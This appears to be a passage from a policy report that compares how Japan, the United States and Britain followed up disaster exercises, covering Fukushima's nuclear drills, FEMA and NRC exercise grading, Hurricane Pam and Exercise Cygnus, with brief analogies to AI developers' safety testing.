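With the center out of action, politicians and advisers in the prime minister's office drew up the evacuation orders. The zone grew from 3 to 10 and then to 20 kilometers in about a day, and many people had to move each time. The orders reached some town halls late and contained little more than an instruction to leave. Officials in Namie moved residents to another part of the town, then had to move them again, and later learned that their route had followed the drifting radioactive material. Four of the five hospitals chosen to treat radiation cases were inside the evacuated area.

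NAIIC counted 146,520 people displaced by government orders and 60 patients who died that March from complications of the evacuation. Hospitals and nursing homes had struggled to find vehicles for their patients and places that would accept them. A ten-year investigation published by the International House of Japan (2026) put disaster-related deaths in Fukushima Prefecture at 2,301 by March 2020. Those deaths occurred over years of displacement and illness, and nobody can say how many a better drill would have prevented.

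The inquiries documented the drill assumptions, the failed center and the confused orders, but the link between the poor drills and the confusion is partly an inference. The Investigation Committee wrote that "one can presume" that too little thought about evacuation and drills was among the underlying causes. It also accepted that some of the repeated moves were probably unavoidable, since nobody knew what was happening inside the reactors. The mayor of Futaba, the town next to the plant, was harsher. Speaking after his whole town had to leave, he said that the drills had merely followed a template.

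The case that better drills would have helped is stronger for the off-site center. If a drill had begun with an earthquake, planners would have had to consider how staff would reach the building and whether its telephones would work. If a drill had extended to 20 kilometers, they would have had to find beds and ambulances for hospital patients. It's less clear that practice would have helped officials use SPEEDI, the computer system that forecast where radioactive material would drift. They used it in the annual drills, but in March 2011 the earthquake cut the connection that supplied data from the plant. The Investigation Committee thought the government would probably have chosen the same evacuation zones even if somebody in the room had mentioned the system.

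Earlier training did help the prefecture with one decision. On the first evening, it could not find out what the central government was doing, so it relied on that training and ordered everyone within 2 kilometers to leave. Half an hour later, the central government ordered evacuation within 3 kilometers.

### How American evaluators grade an exercise

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the US government made FEMA responsible for checking emergency preparedness around nuclear plants. FEMA's Radiological Emergency Preparedness program evaluates state and local plans, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the plants. Every two years, each plant and the communities within roughly ten miles rehearse their response to an accident. Evaluators watch, for example, how a county decides whom to evacuate, how it warns the public and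 how crews check evacuees for contamination.

FEMA's program manual sorts the problems by how much they matter:

- A Level 1 finding is a failure serious enough to put in doubt whether the authorities could protect the public.
- A Level 2 finding is a failure in performance that would not by itself endanger the public.
- A plan issue is a fault in the written plan or procedures.

Evaluators would probably record a Level 1 finding if a county could not warn its residents at all. They would record at most a Level 2 finding if a crew measured radiation correctly but wrote the reading on the wrong form.

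The authorities must correct a Level 1 finding within 120 days of the exercise and demonstrate the correction to FEMA, for instance by repeating the part they failed. This federal requirement has no equivalent in the invented flood exercise, where the two services had to arrange their own retest of the radios. A Level 2 finding can usually wait until the next exercise, two years later, and officials normally correct plan issues when they next revise the plan.

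FEMA has no power over the reactor, but the NRC does. Under an agreement between the two agencies, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the NRC combines FEMA's findings with its own when it decides on licenses and penalties, which range from a notice of violation to a shutdown. NRC rules set a second deadline, of four months, for correcting faults if the commission finds that preparedness no longer gives "reasonable assurance" of protecting the public. If the faults remain after that, the commission must decide whether to close the reactor. The operator can argue against closure on the grounds that the faults are minor at that plant or that temporary measures make up for them.

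The NRC came close to using this power in 1983 at Indian Point, north of New York City. In May it said it would shut the two reactors in June unless emergency planning improved. One of the surrounding counties was refusing to take part in the planning. New York State offered to take on the county's role, and the NRC let the plant keep running.

The rules give the plant's owner a strong reason to fix problems that are local agencies' responsibility, because the company could lose its reactor if a county fails the exercise. Companies therefore pay for local sirens, equipment and training. This lets the agencies make repairs they might otherwise leave undone, and it helps explain why Prior and Roth found the American nuclear program to be an exception.

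### Whether the American exercises are hard enough

A retest can only correct what the first exercise exposed. Everyone knows the dates of American exercises long in advance. Before each one, FEMA and the state sign an "extent-of-play" agreement, which lists what each organization will demonstrate and what it may simulate. For example, a county might send out one school bus and describe how it would call up the rest.

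James Lee Witt, who had run FEMA in the 1990s, reviewed the emergency plans around Indian Point for New York State in 2003. He concluded that the exercises were of limited use for finding weaknesses. He also found that the plans aimed more at complying with regulations than at protecting people from radiation, and that they took too little account of people who would flee without waiting for instructions. FEMA still declared that summer that it had reasonable assurance in the plans.

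The number of findings isn't enough to show how well prepared a county is. A county with no Level 1 findings may be well prepared, or it may have had an easy exercise. FEMA also lets evaluators stop a crew that makes certain mistakes, explain the problem and watch it try again. This is good teaching, but an error corrected on the spot may never count as an open finding.

Announcing exercises in advance is partly justified. Hospitals, schools and volunteer fire companies cannot suspend their normal work for a surprise exercise, and much of what evaluators check, such as whether sirens sound, doesn't depend on surprise. A county that knows the date can test its sirens the week before, which still means that the sirens work during the week of the exercise.

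The agencies have also tried to make the scenarios harder for participants to predict. A FEMA review committee proposed changes to the scenarios in the Federal Register (1998), along with a larger federal role in the exercises. In 2011 the NRC required operators to vary their scenarios. Over eight years, a plant now has to rehearse an armed attack, an accident that escalates quickly and an event with little or no radioactive release.

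But the critics are right that American rules had not required operators to rehearse a long loss of power or accidents at several reactors at once. Both happened at Fukushima, and an NRC task force that studied the disaster in 2011 recommended that plants plan and train for them. Although the United States had a much better way of correcting the failures it found, it was not much better than Japan at anticipating this disaster.

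### What Japan changed

Japan replaced NISA in 2012 with a more independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). That October the NRA extended the zone for special preparations to 30 kilometers, according to The Japan Times (2012), and local governments had until the following March to write their plans.

Niigata Prefecture now rehearses an earthquake and a reactor accident together, which it reportedly avoided doing in 2010. The Japan Times (2014) described a drill in which an earthquake cut the power to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and a reactor lost its cooling. About 1,500 people took part, and the drill exposed a disagreement between national and prefectural officials over when to hand out iodine pills, which protect the thyroid. In January 2021 the prefecture held a drill that combined an earthquake, a reactor accident and snow. Niigata Prefecture's *Nuclear Disaster Drill (Winter Evacuation)*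 (2021) lists the participants as about 50 soldiers and officials, plus four residents.

About 194,800 people took part in Niigata Prefecture's fiscal 2022 drill, according to the prefecture's account (2023). About 193,000 of them were residents of areas where the drill called for people to stay indoors, and only about 1,000 residents practiced leaving. Rehearsing sheltering is reasonable after an evacuation that killed patients, but it does not test the roads. At a public meeting near the plant, a resident recalled that the roads had kept people from evacuating after an earlier earthquake (The Japan Times, 2024).

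The NRA now publicly grades plant operators on their drills. The Japan Times (2018) reported that Kashiwazaki-Kariwa received the lowest rating for fiscal 2017 and that an NRA member called a low rating for TEPCO "unforgivable". The NRA gave most weight to how well operators shared information, which had gone badly in 2011. The law also requires operators to report their drills to the NRA. NRA members and operators then go over the results together, according to Ibaraki Prefecture's summary of its working team's findings. In TEPCO's report on its drill results (2024), the scenario at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa starts with an earthquake that cuts the access routes and ends with no water reaching the reactor.

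Japan's regulator, the NRA, publishes bad grades, so it has largely overcome the old fear of embarrassment, at least about preparedness inside the plant. For preparedness outside the plant, Japan still has no equivalent of the American threat to a plant's license, because the NRA does not review evacuation plans when it decides whether a reactor may run. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four investigations of the accident, found reforms under way but questioned whether those in charge had really begun to put the public's interests ahead of the utilities'.

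Japan's national drill of November 2025 combined an earthquake with a reactor accident. Afterwards, 378 participants answered a Cabinet Office survey. About 96 percent of those who rated their own initial response said that it had gone fully or mostly well. Those working in prefectural and town offices were less positive, with only 3 of 31 choosing "fully". Some participants complained that they stopped receiving news of injuries and fires partway through, so they could not tell whether an evacuation route was safe. The Cabinet Office agreed that planners should prepare more detailed scenarios of earthquake damage for future drills.

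Another participant objected that, in reality, only employees of the nearby city could have reached the off-site center at once, and wanted a more plausible scenario. The drill had the earthquake strike during a monthly inspection, so the government's emergency specialist and a support contractor were already in the building. In its recommendations on assembling staff, the Cabinet Office proposed explaining the assumptions more clearly before the next drill.

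## Hurricane Pam, 2004: a disaster plan left unfinished

Hurricane Pam was an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans in a July 2004 exercise, which FEMA paid for and ran with the state of Louisiana. About 300 officials spent five days working out how to rescue, shelter and treat the people it stranded. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans thirteen months later, the plan from the exercise was still a draft, and nobody had arranged the buses it called for.

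Pam's designers deliberately chose a storm that would overwhelm Louisiana, whereas Japan's nuclear planners had chosen accidents their plan could already handle. Madhu Beriwal, whose company, Innovative Emergency Management (IEM), ran the exercise for FEMA, said at a Senate hearing after Katrina that "most planning tends to look at the event that you can manage" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, 2006).

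### Five years of asking for money

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, and the levees that keep water out also trap it once it gets in. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for the city but veered away at the last moment. Officials met in the fall of 1999 to work out what a direct hit would have done, and in August 2000 Louisiana asked FEMA to pay for a plan. FEMA did not respond, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate committee's final report on Katrina.

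A new FEMA director visited in 2001 and was surprised to find no federal plan for such a storm. FEMA then paid a contractor $97,000 to gather information. In January 2002, a month after the organizers' first meeting, FEMA headquarters told them there would be no more money. The planners revived the project in December 2002, but headquarters refused again, according to *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), a written statement by Sean Fontenot, Louisiana's former chief planner. FEMA had also moved staff to homeland security work after the September 11 attacks. Similarly, another emergency later drew staff away from the follow-up to Exercise Cygnus, Britain's 2016 pandemic exercise.

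In November 2003 the planners briefed a White House adviser, who was astonished that no plan existed and promised to help. FEMA headquarters found money the following March, but the planners had to spend it by September 30, the end of the federal fiscal year. IEM won the contract in May and had 53 days to do preparation for the event that would normally take six months to a year.

That left no time for the usual order of writing a plan and then testing it, so the organizers presented officials with a storm and its consequences and had them write the plan in response. Fontenot explained that the exercise had no formal evaluation because its purpose was to produce a plan. It therefore skipped the step in which evaluators normally turn findings into corrective actions with owners and deadlines.

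### What the smaller budget left out

The first proposal covered 14 topics in 14 days, from evacuation before the storm to rebuilding. FEMA headquarters said it cost too much. The planners cut the event to eight days and dropped six topics, including evacuation before landfall. Three of the eight days still dealt with the period before the storm, but only FEMA and state officials took part on those days.

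There were sensible reasons for the choice. Beriwal told the senators that every hurricane exercise in the region for 20 to 25 years had been about evacuation, and none had covered the aftermath. Wayne Fairley, who headed response operations in FEMA's regional office, told Senate investigators that the state believed it had evacuation under control. But in 2002 the regional office had published a summary of a study that found about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transportation. Fairley conceded at the hearing that, in hindsight, evacuation was a very important element.

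Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, also blamed the cuts for the scenario's lack of a levee breach. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* repeated the point and described the simulated storm as less severe than originally planned. The missing breach probably mattered less. Water still poured over the levees in the scenario and flooded the city 10 to 20 feet deep, so officials faced much the same rescue problem.

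### The forecasts and the real storm

IEM worked out the consequences of a slow Category 3 hurricane in detail and checked some of the estimates with local emergency managers. Beriwal (2006), in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, her written statement to the hearing, compared them with the early figures for Katrina:

| | Pam forecast | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Flooding in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
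| People in Louisiana without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| Hospitals affected | 15 percent across 13 parishes | All in New Orleans |
| Share of people who left before landfall | 36 percent | 80 to 90 percent |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | About 1,100, with over 3,000 people missing |

Floodwater covered 80 percent of the city, according to Government Executive (2015). Some of Beriwal's other comparisons make the forecasts look closer to the outcome than they were. For example, she compared a forecast of 233,986 collapsed buildings with 250,000 destroyed homes. But the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA’s Disaster Management Activities* (2006) estimated that about 300,000 homes in three states had been destroyed or damaged, including those with minor damage.

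The exercise forecast far more deaths than Katrina caused. Beriwal pointed out that many more people left than the Pam scenario had assumed, but this can explain only part of the difference. In the scenario, about 1.2 million of the 1.9 million residents and tourists stayed, and roughly 5 percent of them died. If 10 to 20 percent stayed for Katrina, the same death rate would still have meant between 10,000 and 19,000 deaths. Katrina also moved faster than Pam and passed east of the city. Some federal participants had thought the estimate was too high during the exercise.

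The more useful forecast for planning was that 200,000 to 300,000 people would need to be evacuated after landfall, so someone would have to find vehicles for them.

### The year after the exercise

IEM produced a 120-page draft plan on August 6, 2004, two weeks after the exercise. Louisiana asked FEMA to fund more workshops, and the organizers scheduled one for September. They postponed it because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1 percent of the $1.5 million it had committed to the project by the following August. Fontenot blamed a budget rule. FEMA had paid the state with end-of-year money, which it could not legally spend on travel by federal employees.

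The next workshop, on shelters, housing and medical care, took place from November 29 to December 3, and IEM issued a consolidated draft in January 2005. The state wanted a second large exercise to cover transportation, communications and security, among other subjects. FEMA did not fund it, so the planners covered transportation in a smaller workshop instead, on July 25–29, 2005, a month before Katrina.

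Participants agreed that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a hurricane struck. They reported that they had finished planning how to distribute supplies but were "less than 10% done" with transportation. The head of New Orleans' emergency office warned that the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers and had not finished negotiating with other transport companies.

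A medical workshop ended on August 24. On August 27, two days before landfall, IEM hurriedly delivered a draft of the transportation plan. The medical section was nearly complete by then but still lacked a way to move patients out of flooded hospitals. The next phase, in which planners would check whether agencies had the resources to carry out the drafts, had not started.

The July 2004 exercise went ahead because it had a contract, a date and funding that would expire. The follow-up work had none of these. Louisiana had to go back to FEMA for each workshop, and nobody had set a date or committed money for hiring the buses and drivers. An AI developer could make the same mistake by paying for safety tests without budgeting for fixing the problems they find.

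### Who was supposed to bring the buses

Collins asked the witnesses whether it had been clear who was responsible for the buses. Fairley, Fontenot and Beriwal all said that local governments were responsible first, then the state, then FEMA for whatever was still missing. The July timeline assigned the buses to "Local/State/Federal". No single body had to produce 600 buses, although everyone understood the legal order.

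New Orleans was primarily responsible for providing buses but did not have the drivers. FEMA could draw on national resources, but Fontenot said it would have had no authority to provide buses 50 hours before landfall because the president would not yet have declared an emergency.

That obstacle was smaller in practice than it sounds. The president declared an emergency in Louisiana on August 27. The Senate committee found in *Hurricane Katrina* that the governor's request had not included transportation, but that federal officials could have offered it without being asked. The inspector general also judged FEMA's existing legal authority sufficient. But Fugate (2015), testifying as head of FEMA, said the agency had needed stronger powers to act early, which Congress gave it after the storm.

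### Did the plan save lives?

At the January 2006 hearing, the people who had worked on Pam defended it. Jesse St. Amant, the emergency director of Plaquemines Parish, south of New Orleans, called it a success story. Beriwal said it had helped save lives and that responders had used about 75 percent of its ideas. In her written statement, she attributed the 75 percent figure to a federal official's guess. She was defending her own company's work, and Fontenot had joined the company three months before Katrina.

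Still, her examples are specific, and the Senate committee accepted several of them. FEMA's director recalled that copies of the plan were "all over FEMA" as the storm approached. Officials were still searching the plan for instructions early on August 28, when the night manager of the national coordination center noticed that federal agencies had not yet dealt with some of the tasks it gave them.

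The best-known idea was the "lily pad" rescue. Boats and helicopters would take people from the floodwater to the nearest dry ground, and other crews would then move them to medical staging areas and shelters. Rescuers saved about 60,000 people after Katrina, but many of those people waited for days on dry ground without food or water because no vehicles came. *Hurricane Pam* called the concept only half successful. Agencies could get people to dry ground with boats and helicopters they already controlled, but they needed the buses to move them onward.

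The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* also found that officials had put only some of the lessons into practice. FEMA's Scott Wells told the committee's investigators that Louisiana was supposed to write detailed plans in six areas and had made progress in only one, medical evacuation. Walter Maestri, the emergency director of Jefferson Parish, blamed FEMA. He had understood Pam as a "contract" under which federal supplies would arrive after 48 to 72 hours, and said substantial help took 11 days to arrive.

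Each man was criticizing another level of government, so their accounts don't establish who broke a promise. Beriwal called the draft, which local and state officials were supposed to develop further, a "bridging document" between existing plans. The FEMA director, the governor and the mayor of New Orleans did not take part in the exercise. Mark Wallace, who helped design it, told Senate investigators that binding agreements would have been possible if they had.

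### The lessons that stuck

Officials made a number of changes after Pam, mostly cheap ones that a single organization could make on its own. The claim that they ignored the lessons of Pam, quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Hurricane Katrina fueled major reforms at FEMA. Now, its future is uncertain*, therefore goes too far.

State transportation officials used lessons from Pam and earlier hurricanes to improve "contraflow", in which police turn inbound highway lanes into outbound ones. They adjusted traffic lights and arranged to stop roadworks. The House Select Committee reported that more than 1.2 million people left in the 48 hours before Katrina's landfall, and that officials at every level called contraflow a success. Plaquemines Parish sent an evacuation guide to every home about a month before the storm.

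These measures helped people with cars the most. New Orleans had promised in its emergency plan to provide transportation for people without them, but it did not. Hospitals had a similar problem because they needed vehicles, staff and beds that other organizations controlled.

Fontenot's office also rewrote the state's emergency plan, which was due for an update anyway. The new version, dated April 2005, moved responsibility for transportation from the National Guard to the state transportation department. This was easy to do, but it did not give the department any buses. According to *Hurricane Katrina*, the department was unprepared for its new role, and this delayed the search for buses after the storm.

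Even inexpensive measures under local control could fail. As many as 200 city buses survived the storm in a safe place, but New Orleans failed to use them promptly because city officials did not communicate with one another.

Pam's defenders also argued that they ran out of time. Beriwal estimated that writing a plan, training people and testing it normally takes two and a half to four and a half years. Katrina came 13 months after the first workshop, so it would be unfair to expect a finished plan. But Louisiana had first asked for money five years before Katrina, which was long enough even by her slowest estimate. FEMA's early refusals therefore probably did more damage than the missing $15,000, although a finished plan would still have needed buses and drivers. The Senate committee also criticized Louisiana for not covering the small funding gaps itself.

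The inspector general linked FEMA's difficulties during Katrina partly to its failure to fix problems found in earlier disasters and exercises. It recommended a stronger system for correcting such problems. A later review by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2008) recorded testimony that FEMA had made progress in many areas but was still not fully prepared for a catastrophe.

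## Exercise Cygnus, 2016: pandemic lessons that no one was made to finish

In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. Public Health England, the agency that ran it, concluded that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic and recorded 22 lessons. Unlike the planners of Hurricane Pam, who had to ask for money one workshop at a time, the officials who followed up Cygnus had a standing board, a work plan and a committee of ministers to report to. Even so, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic.

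### Swan flu

More than 950 people took part. They came from 13 government departments, the health services, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons and eight of the 42 local resilience forums, in which councils, emergency services and health bodies plan together. Most stayed at their usual workplaces and communicated by email and telephone. The exercise centered on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, and ministers chaired two of them.

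According to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the published version of its report, the scenario started in the seventh week of a "swan flu" outbreak. The virus could affect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people, and the vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived. On the first day, officials considered "population-based triage", reserving scarce hospital treatment for patients with a good chance of recovery. The National Health Service (NHS) also proposed to free beds by moving patients into care homes, but local responders doubted that the homes could support them. During the exercise, a regional public health team posted a message that "The UK is well prepared for Swan Flu".

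Public Health England found the command structure sound, but judged the country's plans, policies and capability "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The national strategy dated from 2011 and referred to some plans and organizations that no longer existed. Some participants arrived without plans, or with plans so new that nobody had trained to use them. Others relied on what colleagues remembered of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009.

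The lessons were much less precise than the verdict. Lesson 21 listed seven departments that should "work together" on handling large numbers of deaths. In Lesson 22 of its *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), Public Health England wrote that "further work is required" on contingency plans and guidance, without naming who should do it. In the introduction, the agency suggested that the "appropriate organisations" review the lessons to see whether they needed to act. Savoia and colleagues had criticized the same vagueness in American reports.

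### The board and the committee

In February 2017 Prime Minister Theresa May chaired a meeting of the ministerial committee responsible for civil emergencies. Ministers asked officials to consider whether non-essential workers should stay at home in a pandemic, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways of slowing the spread. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, found that nobody at the meeting mentioned the central conclusion of Cygnus.

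In March the government set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health chaired jointly. The board's work plan covered hospital capacity, social care, deaths, staff absence, emergency legislation and public communication, but it left out all three of the ministers' requests.

The board was supposed to finish by early 2018. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, warned that the program still lacked resources, especially in the health department. In April 2018 the two ministers responsible wrote to the committee that more work remained, and promised another update in early 2019. But the committee had not met since February 2017 and never met again.

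The board also stopped meeting between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal, under a program called Operation Yellowhammer. In January 2019 the secretariat kept a few other essential activities going and paused the rest. When the board met again that November, it heard that some areas probably had far less capacity to handle deaths than the plans assumed. Its next meeting was on January 23, 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading.

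Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the board had reassured him because it was "a structure, a resourced structure to make it happen", but it did not meet for a year of his time in office.

### What officials counted as complete

In June 2020 officials reviewed all 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus. They counted eight as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress, according to a table that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published.

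Some of these judgments were generous. Officials marked the lessons on triage and hospital capacity as complete because the NHS had written two briefing papers for the chief medical officer. The papers were unpublished, and at the board's last meeting before the pandemic the NHS was still developing the guidance that hospitals would use. But officials marked the lesson on antiviral drugs as ongoing because they keep those plans under permanent review. The figure of 14 is approximate, but reclassifying two or three lessons would still leave about half of the total unfinished.

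In *Annex A*, a short public account of the exercise from the Department of Health and Social Care, the government said that it had accepted all the recommendations and that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward". That phrase was broad enough to cover every lesson, including lesson 22, which officials had marked as paused in the June table.

By Scotland's own count, 8 of the 22 recommendations were incomplete there when the pandemic struck. These included expanding social care, checking that masks and other protective equipment fitted staff, and updating the 2011 strategy. The Scottish and British figures aren't strictly comparable, since each government judged its own work. Scotland's flu board also did not meet for several months in 2018 and 2019, partly because of Yellowhammer. In Wales, officials seem to have waited for the British board to update the 2011 strategy before acting.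 In Northern Ireland, an internal email from November 2019 described the emergency planning branch's overall position as "dire".

### Social care: a lesson with a name beside it

British officials had known about the problem in social care for years before Cygnus, but no one had finished dealing with it. A 2003 exercise led to a recommendation for a care homes strategy, and a 2009 exercise in Wales led to a call for more work on social care. In 2014, another Welsh exercise raised doubts about whether privately owned care homes had robust plans for looking after vulnerable people in a pandemic.

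Two of the 22 lessons from Cygnus dealt with social care capacity. Under lesson 18, two government departments and the local directors of adult social services were to develop a way of measuring how many people the care system could look after in a pandemic. Lesson 19 was that the possibility of finding more buildings and staff "should be examined", without naming anyone to examine it.

The board turned this into a two-year program. In the first year, officials wrote a policy paper on expanding care, and the directors' association completed advice for its members in spring 2018. By February 2019, officials had also sent a draft strategy for care outside hospitals to the devolved governments and the medical colleges for comment. Then the staff moved to preparations for leaving the European Union. Work stopped on the second year's tasks, which were to agree how care providers would report their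 situation during a pandemic and to publish guidance for them. Planning based on the directors' advice also stopped.

The finished work was mostly for people in government. Care homes, which would have to take the hospital patients, were still waiting for their guidance. Private care home companies could not learn from the Cygnus report either, because the government had not shared it with them.

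In the June 2020 table, officials named the Department of Health and Social Care as the owner of this work. The department could write policy, but its power was limited because private companies ran many of the care homes and local authorities had their own responsibilities for care. Hammond had warned that the program was short of resources, and the ministerial committee that could have demanded progress no longer met. An AI developer could similarly assign a safety problem to a team that lacks the staff to fix it and the power to delay a release.

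The prison service, by contrast, controlled its own institutions. Cygnus was the first test of prison plans, and afterwards the service reviewed its preparedness and wrote an operational policy, which it used in the first months of Covid-19. The guidance for care homes was still on hold when the pandemic came. Officials marked the prison service's part of the work as complete, though that is the government's own assessment.

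By the spring of 2020 the health department was collecting data from care homes every day and still looking for ways to fill the gaps. It's harder to say what finishing lessons 18 and 19 would have changed. Lesson 18 would have produced a method for measuring capacity but no extra beds, and lesson 19 would have produced only a study. Hallett left the performance of the care sector to a later part of the inquiry, so her findings on Cygnus cannot show how many care home deaths better preparation would have prevented.

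### The same findings since 2003

British officials had rehearsed for outbreaks many times before Cygnus. The table lists four problems that became urgent in 2020 and shows where each appears in Hallett's account of earlier exercises. The table leaves out two exercises from 2015, one on hospital beds for Ebola patients and one on sharing laboratory samples between countries.

| Exercise | Disease | Testing and tracing | Isolation | Protective equipment | Borders |
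|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipshape, England and Wales, 2003 | SARS | Contact tracing | Quarantine | Stocks and storage | Health security at the border |
| Goliath, Northern Ireland, 2003 | SARS | Contact tracing that can expand | – | – | – |
| Bennachie, Scotland, 2004 | SARS | – | Too few facilities | Shortage | – |
| Winter Willow, UK, 2007 | Influenza | – | – | Stockpile of masks | – |
| Taliesin, Wales, 2009 | Influenza | – | – | – | – |
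| Cygnus, Wales, 2014 | Influenza | – | – | – | – |
| Alice, England, February 2016 | MERS | Plan to expand testing | Quarantine or self-isolation | Sufficient supply | Screening at ports of entry |
| Silver Swan, Scotland, April 2016 | Influenza | – | – | Distribution and fitting | – |
| Cygnus, UK, October 2016 | Influenza | – | – | Raised during preparation | – |

Hallett writes that testing, tracing, isolation and border controls came up "frequently", but in her account they appear only in exercises on SARS and MERS, two dangerous coronavirus diseases, and border controls appear in only two of those exercises. Protective equipment did come up frequently. Her summaries are brief, so a blank in the table does not prove that nobody raised the point.

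Still, the pattern matches how the government divided its planning. It expected a pandemic to be influenza, which it assumed would spread widely whatever the government did. For diseases such as MERS, it had specialist arrangements for small numbers of patients. After the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, the NHS commissioned four treatment centers in England for dangerous airborne diseases, with eight beds in total.

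The exercise most similar to Covid-19 was Alice, held eight months before Cygnus. Officials held a tabletop discussion of an imagined MERS outbreak that began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. They asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a paper on South Korea's experience and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

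The Department of Health had commissioned the exercise and was responsible for assigning the actions, but never did. Sir Christopher Wormald, its most senior civil servant, told the inquiry that the department had only partly carried out some of them. Nobody completed the paper on South Korea or the plan for quarantine. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that understanding the Asian response earlier might have helped it start building testing systems sooner.

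### Whether an influenza exercise could have helped

One objection is that Cygnus was about the wrong disease. According to NHS Providers' *Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 week 3*, Emma Reed, a health department official, said in evidence that the department had planned for pandemic influenza, which it had been told was the highest risk. It had expected a new infectious disease to stay within hospitals and other health settings and to kill few people.

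The objection is right about containment. Because the scenario began in the seventh week, participants never had to decide whether to close borders, trace contacts or order people to stay at home. The Foreign Office noted in the June 2020 table that Cygnus had not covered how a pandemic would affect international travel. The British government could have finished all 22 lessons and still had no mass testing system in January 2020.

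But much of the work did not depend on the type of virus. Care homes need staff and guidance in any pandemic, and hospitals need a way to ration beds. The best evidence is the emergency legislation that officials drafted for influenza after Cygnus, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. In February 2017, ministers had also asked for planning for different kinds of pandemic and for stronger measures against transmission. That work might have narrowed the gap, but the board left it out of its plan.

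The objection also doesn't cover Alice, which was about a coronavirus. But its scale was small, since officials considered 50 cases a large outbreak. Hallett found that before 2020 no part of the United Kingdom had held an exercise on a new disease spreading through the whole population. She concluded that the country would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its exercises. That seems likely for social care and for the plans that had to be improvised, but she doesn't estimate the difference in deaths.

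### Why the work stopped

Hallett gives several causes for the inaction, starting with competing priorities. Many witnesses blamed Yellowhammer, and Reed confirmed that important parts of the flu program ranked below it. The June 2020 table also directly links no-deal planning to the stalled work on social care and on an overall plan for running the pandemic response.

However, the program was already in trouble. Hammond told the board in November 2018 that no-deal work had grown sharply over the previous few months. By then the board had missed its original deadline, and the ministerial committee had not met for 21 months. Hallett concluded that the board would have finished late even without Yellowhammer. Other emergencies had the same effect on a smaller scale. The Cabinet Office had diverted staff and attention to at least 32 events since 2009, and the Ebola outbreak had delayed Cygnus,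 which officials began planning in 2014.

Ministers replied that no-deal planning had also helped. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the inquiry that it had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Michael Gove, another minister, agreed. Dowden was defending decisions that officials had briefed him on, but other evidence supports part of the claim. Hallett heard that the government had built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about supply chains. The June 2020 table also lists better reporting between local areas and the national government as a benefit of the preparations. None of this made up for the lack of guidance for care homes or a plan for quarantine. Yellowhammer improved the government's general ability to handle a crisis but delayed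 much of the work specific to a pandemic.

Hallett's second cause is bureaucracy, meaning that officials created processes for solving problems instead of solving them. Plenty of evidence supports this. England, Scotland and Wales all relied on flu boards that did not finish their work, and the existence of the British board reassured a minister when it should have worried him. But the same bureaucracy did produce the draft legislation. A few officials in London could write a bill, whereas preparing thousands of care homes needed money and cooperation from people outside government.

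The loss of institutional memory explains the repetition between 2003 and 2016 better than it explains what happened after Cygnus. Ministers and officials change jobs often, and few who took part in the SARS exercises would still have been in their posts 13 years later. But after Cygnus, officials had a list of the lessons and a work plan, and in November 2019 they could still describe which parts were unfinished.

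Hallett calls a lack of openness only a "possible" cause. Officials had refused freedom of information requests for the Cygnus report. A government lawyer put the chance of losing a legal challenge over the refusals at 50 to 70 percent, according to internal advice published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The UK government published the report in *UK pandemic preparedness* (2020) on October 20, 2020, exactly four years after the exercise ended. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, had obtained it earlier that year through another organization's legal action. The association did not hear of Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, told the inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning.

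Publishing the report would have let councils and care companies prepare on their own, and it might have embarrassed ministers into reviving the committee. But it would not have given anyone the power to make a department finish acting on the lessons. The health department faced nothing like the deadlines and license threats that back up American nuclear exercises.

### Exercise Pegasus and the new rules

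In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, Hallett calls for the four governments to hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. After any civil emergency exercise, the government concerned should publish a report within three months and, within six months, an action plan that names the body responsible for each step. Each government's leader or deputy leader should also chair a single ministerial committee for emergencies that meets regularly.

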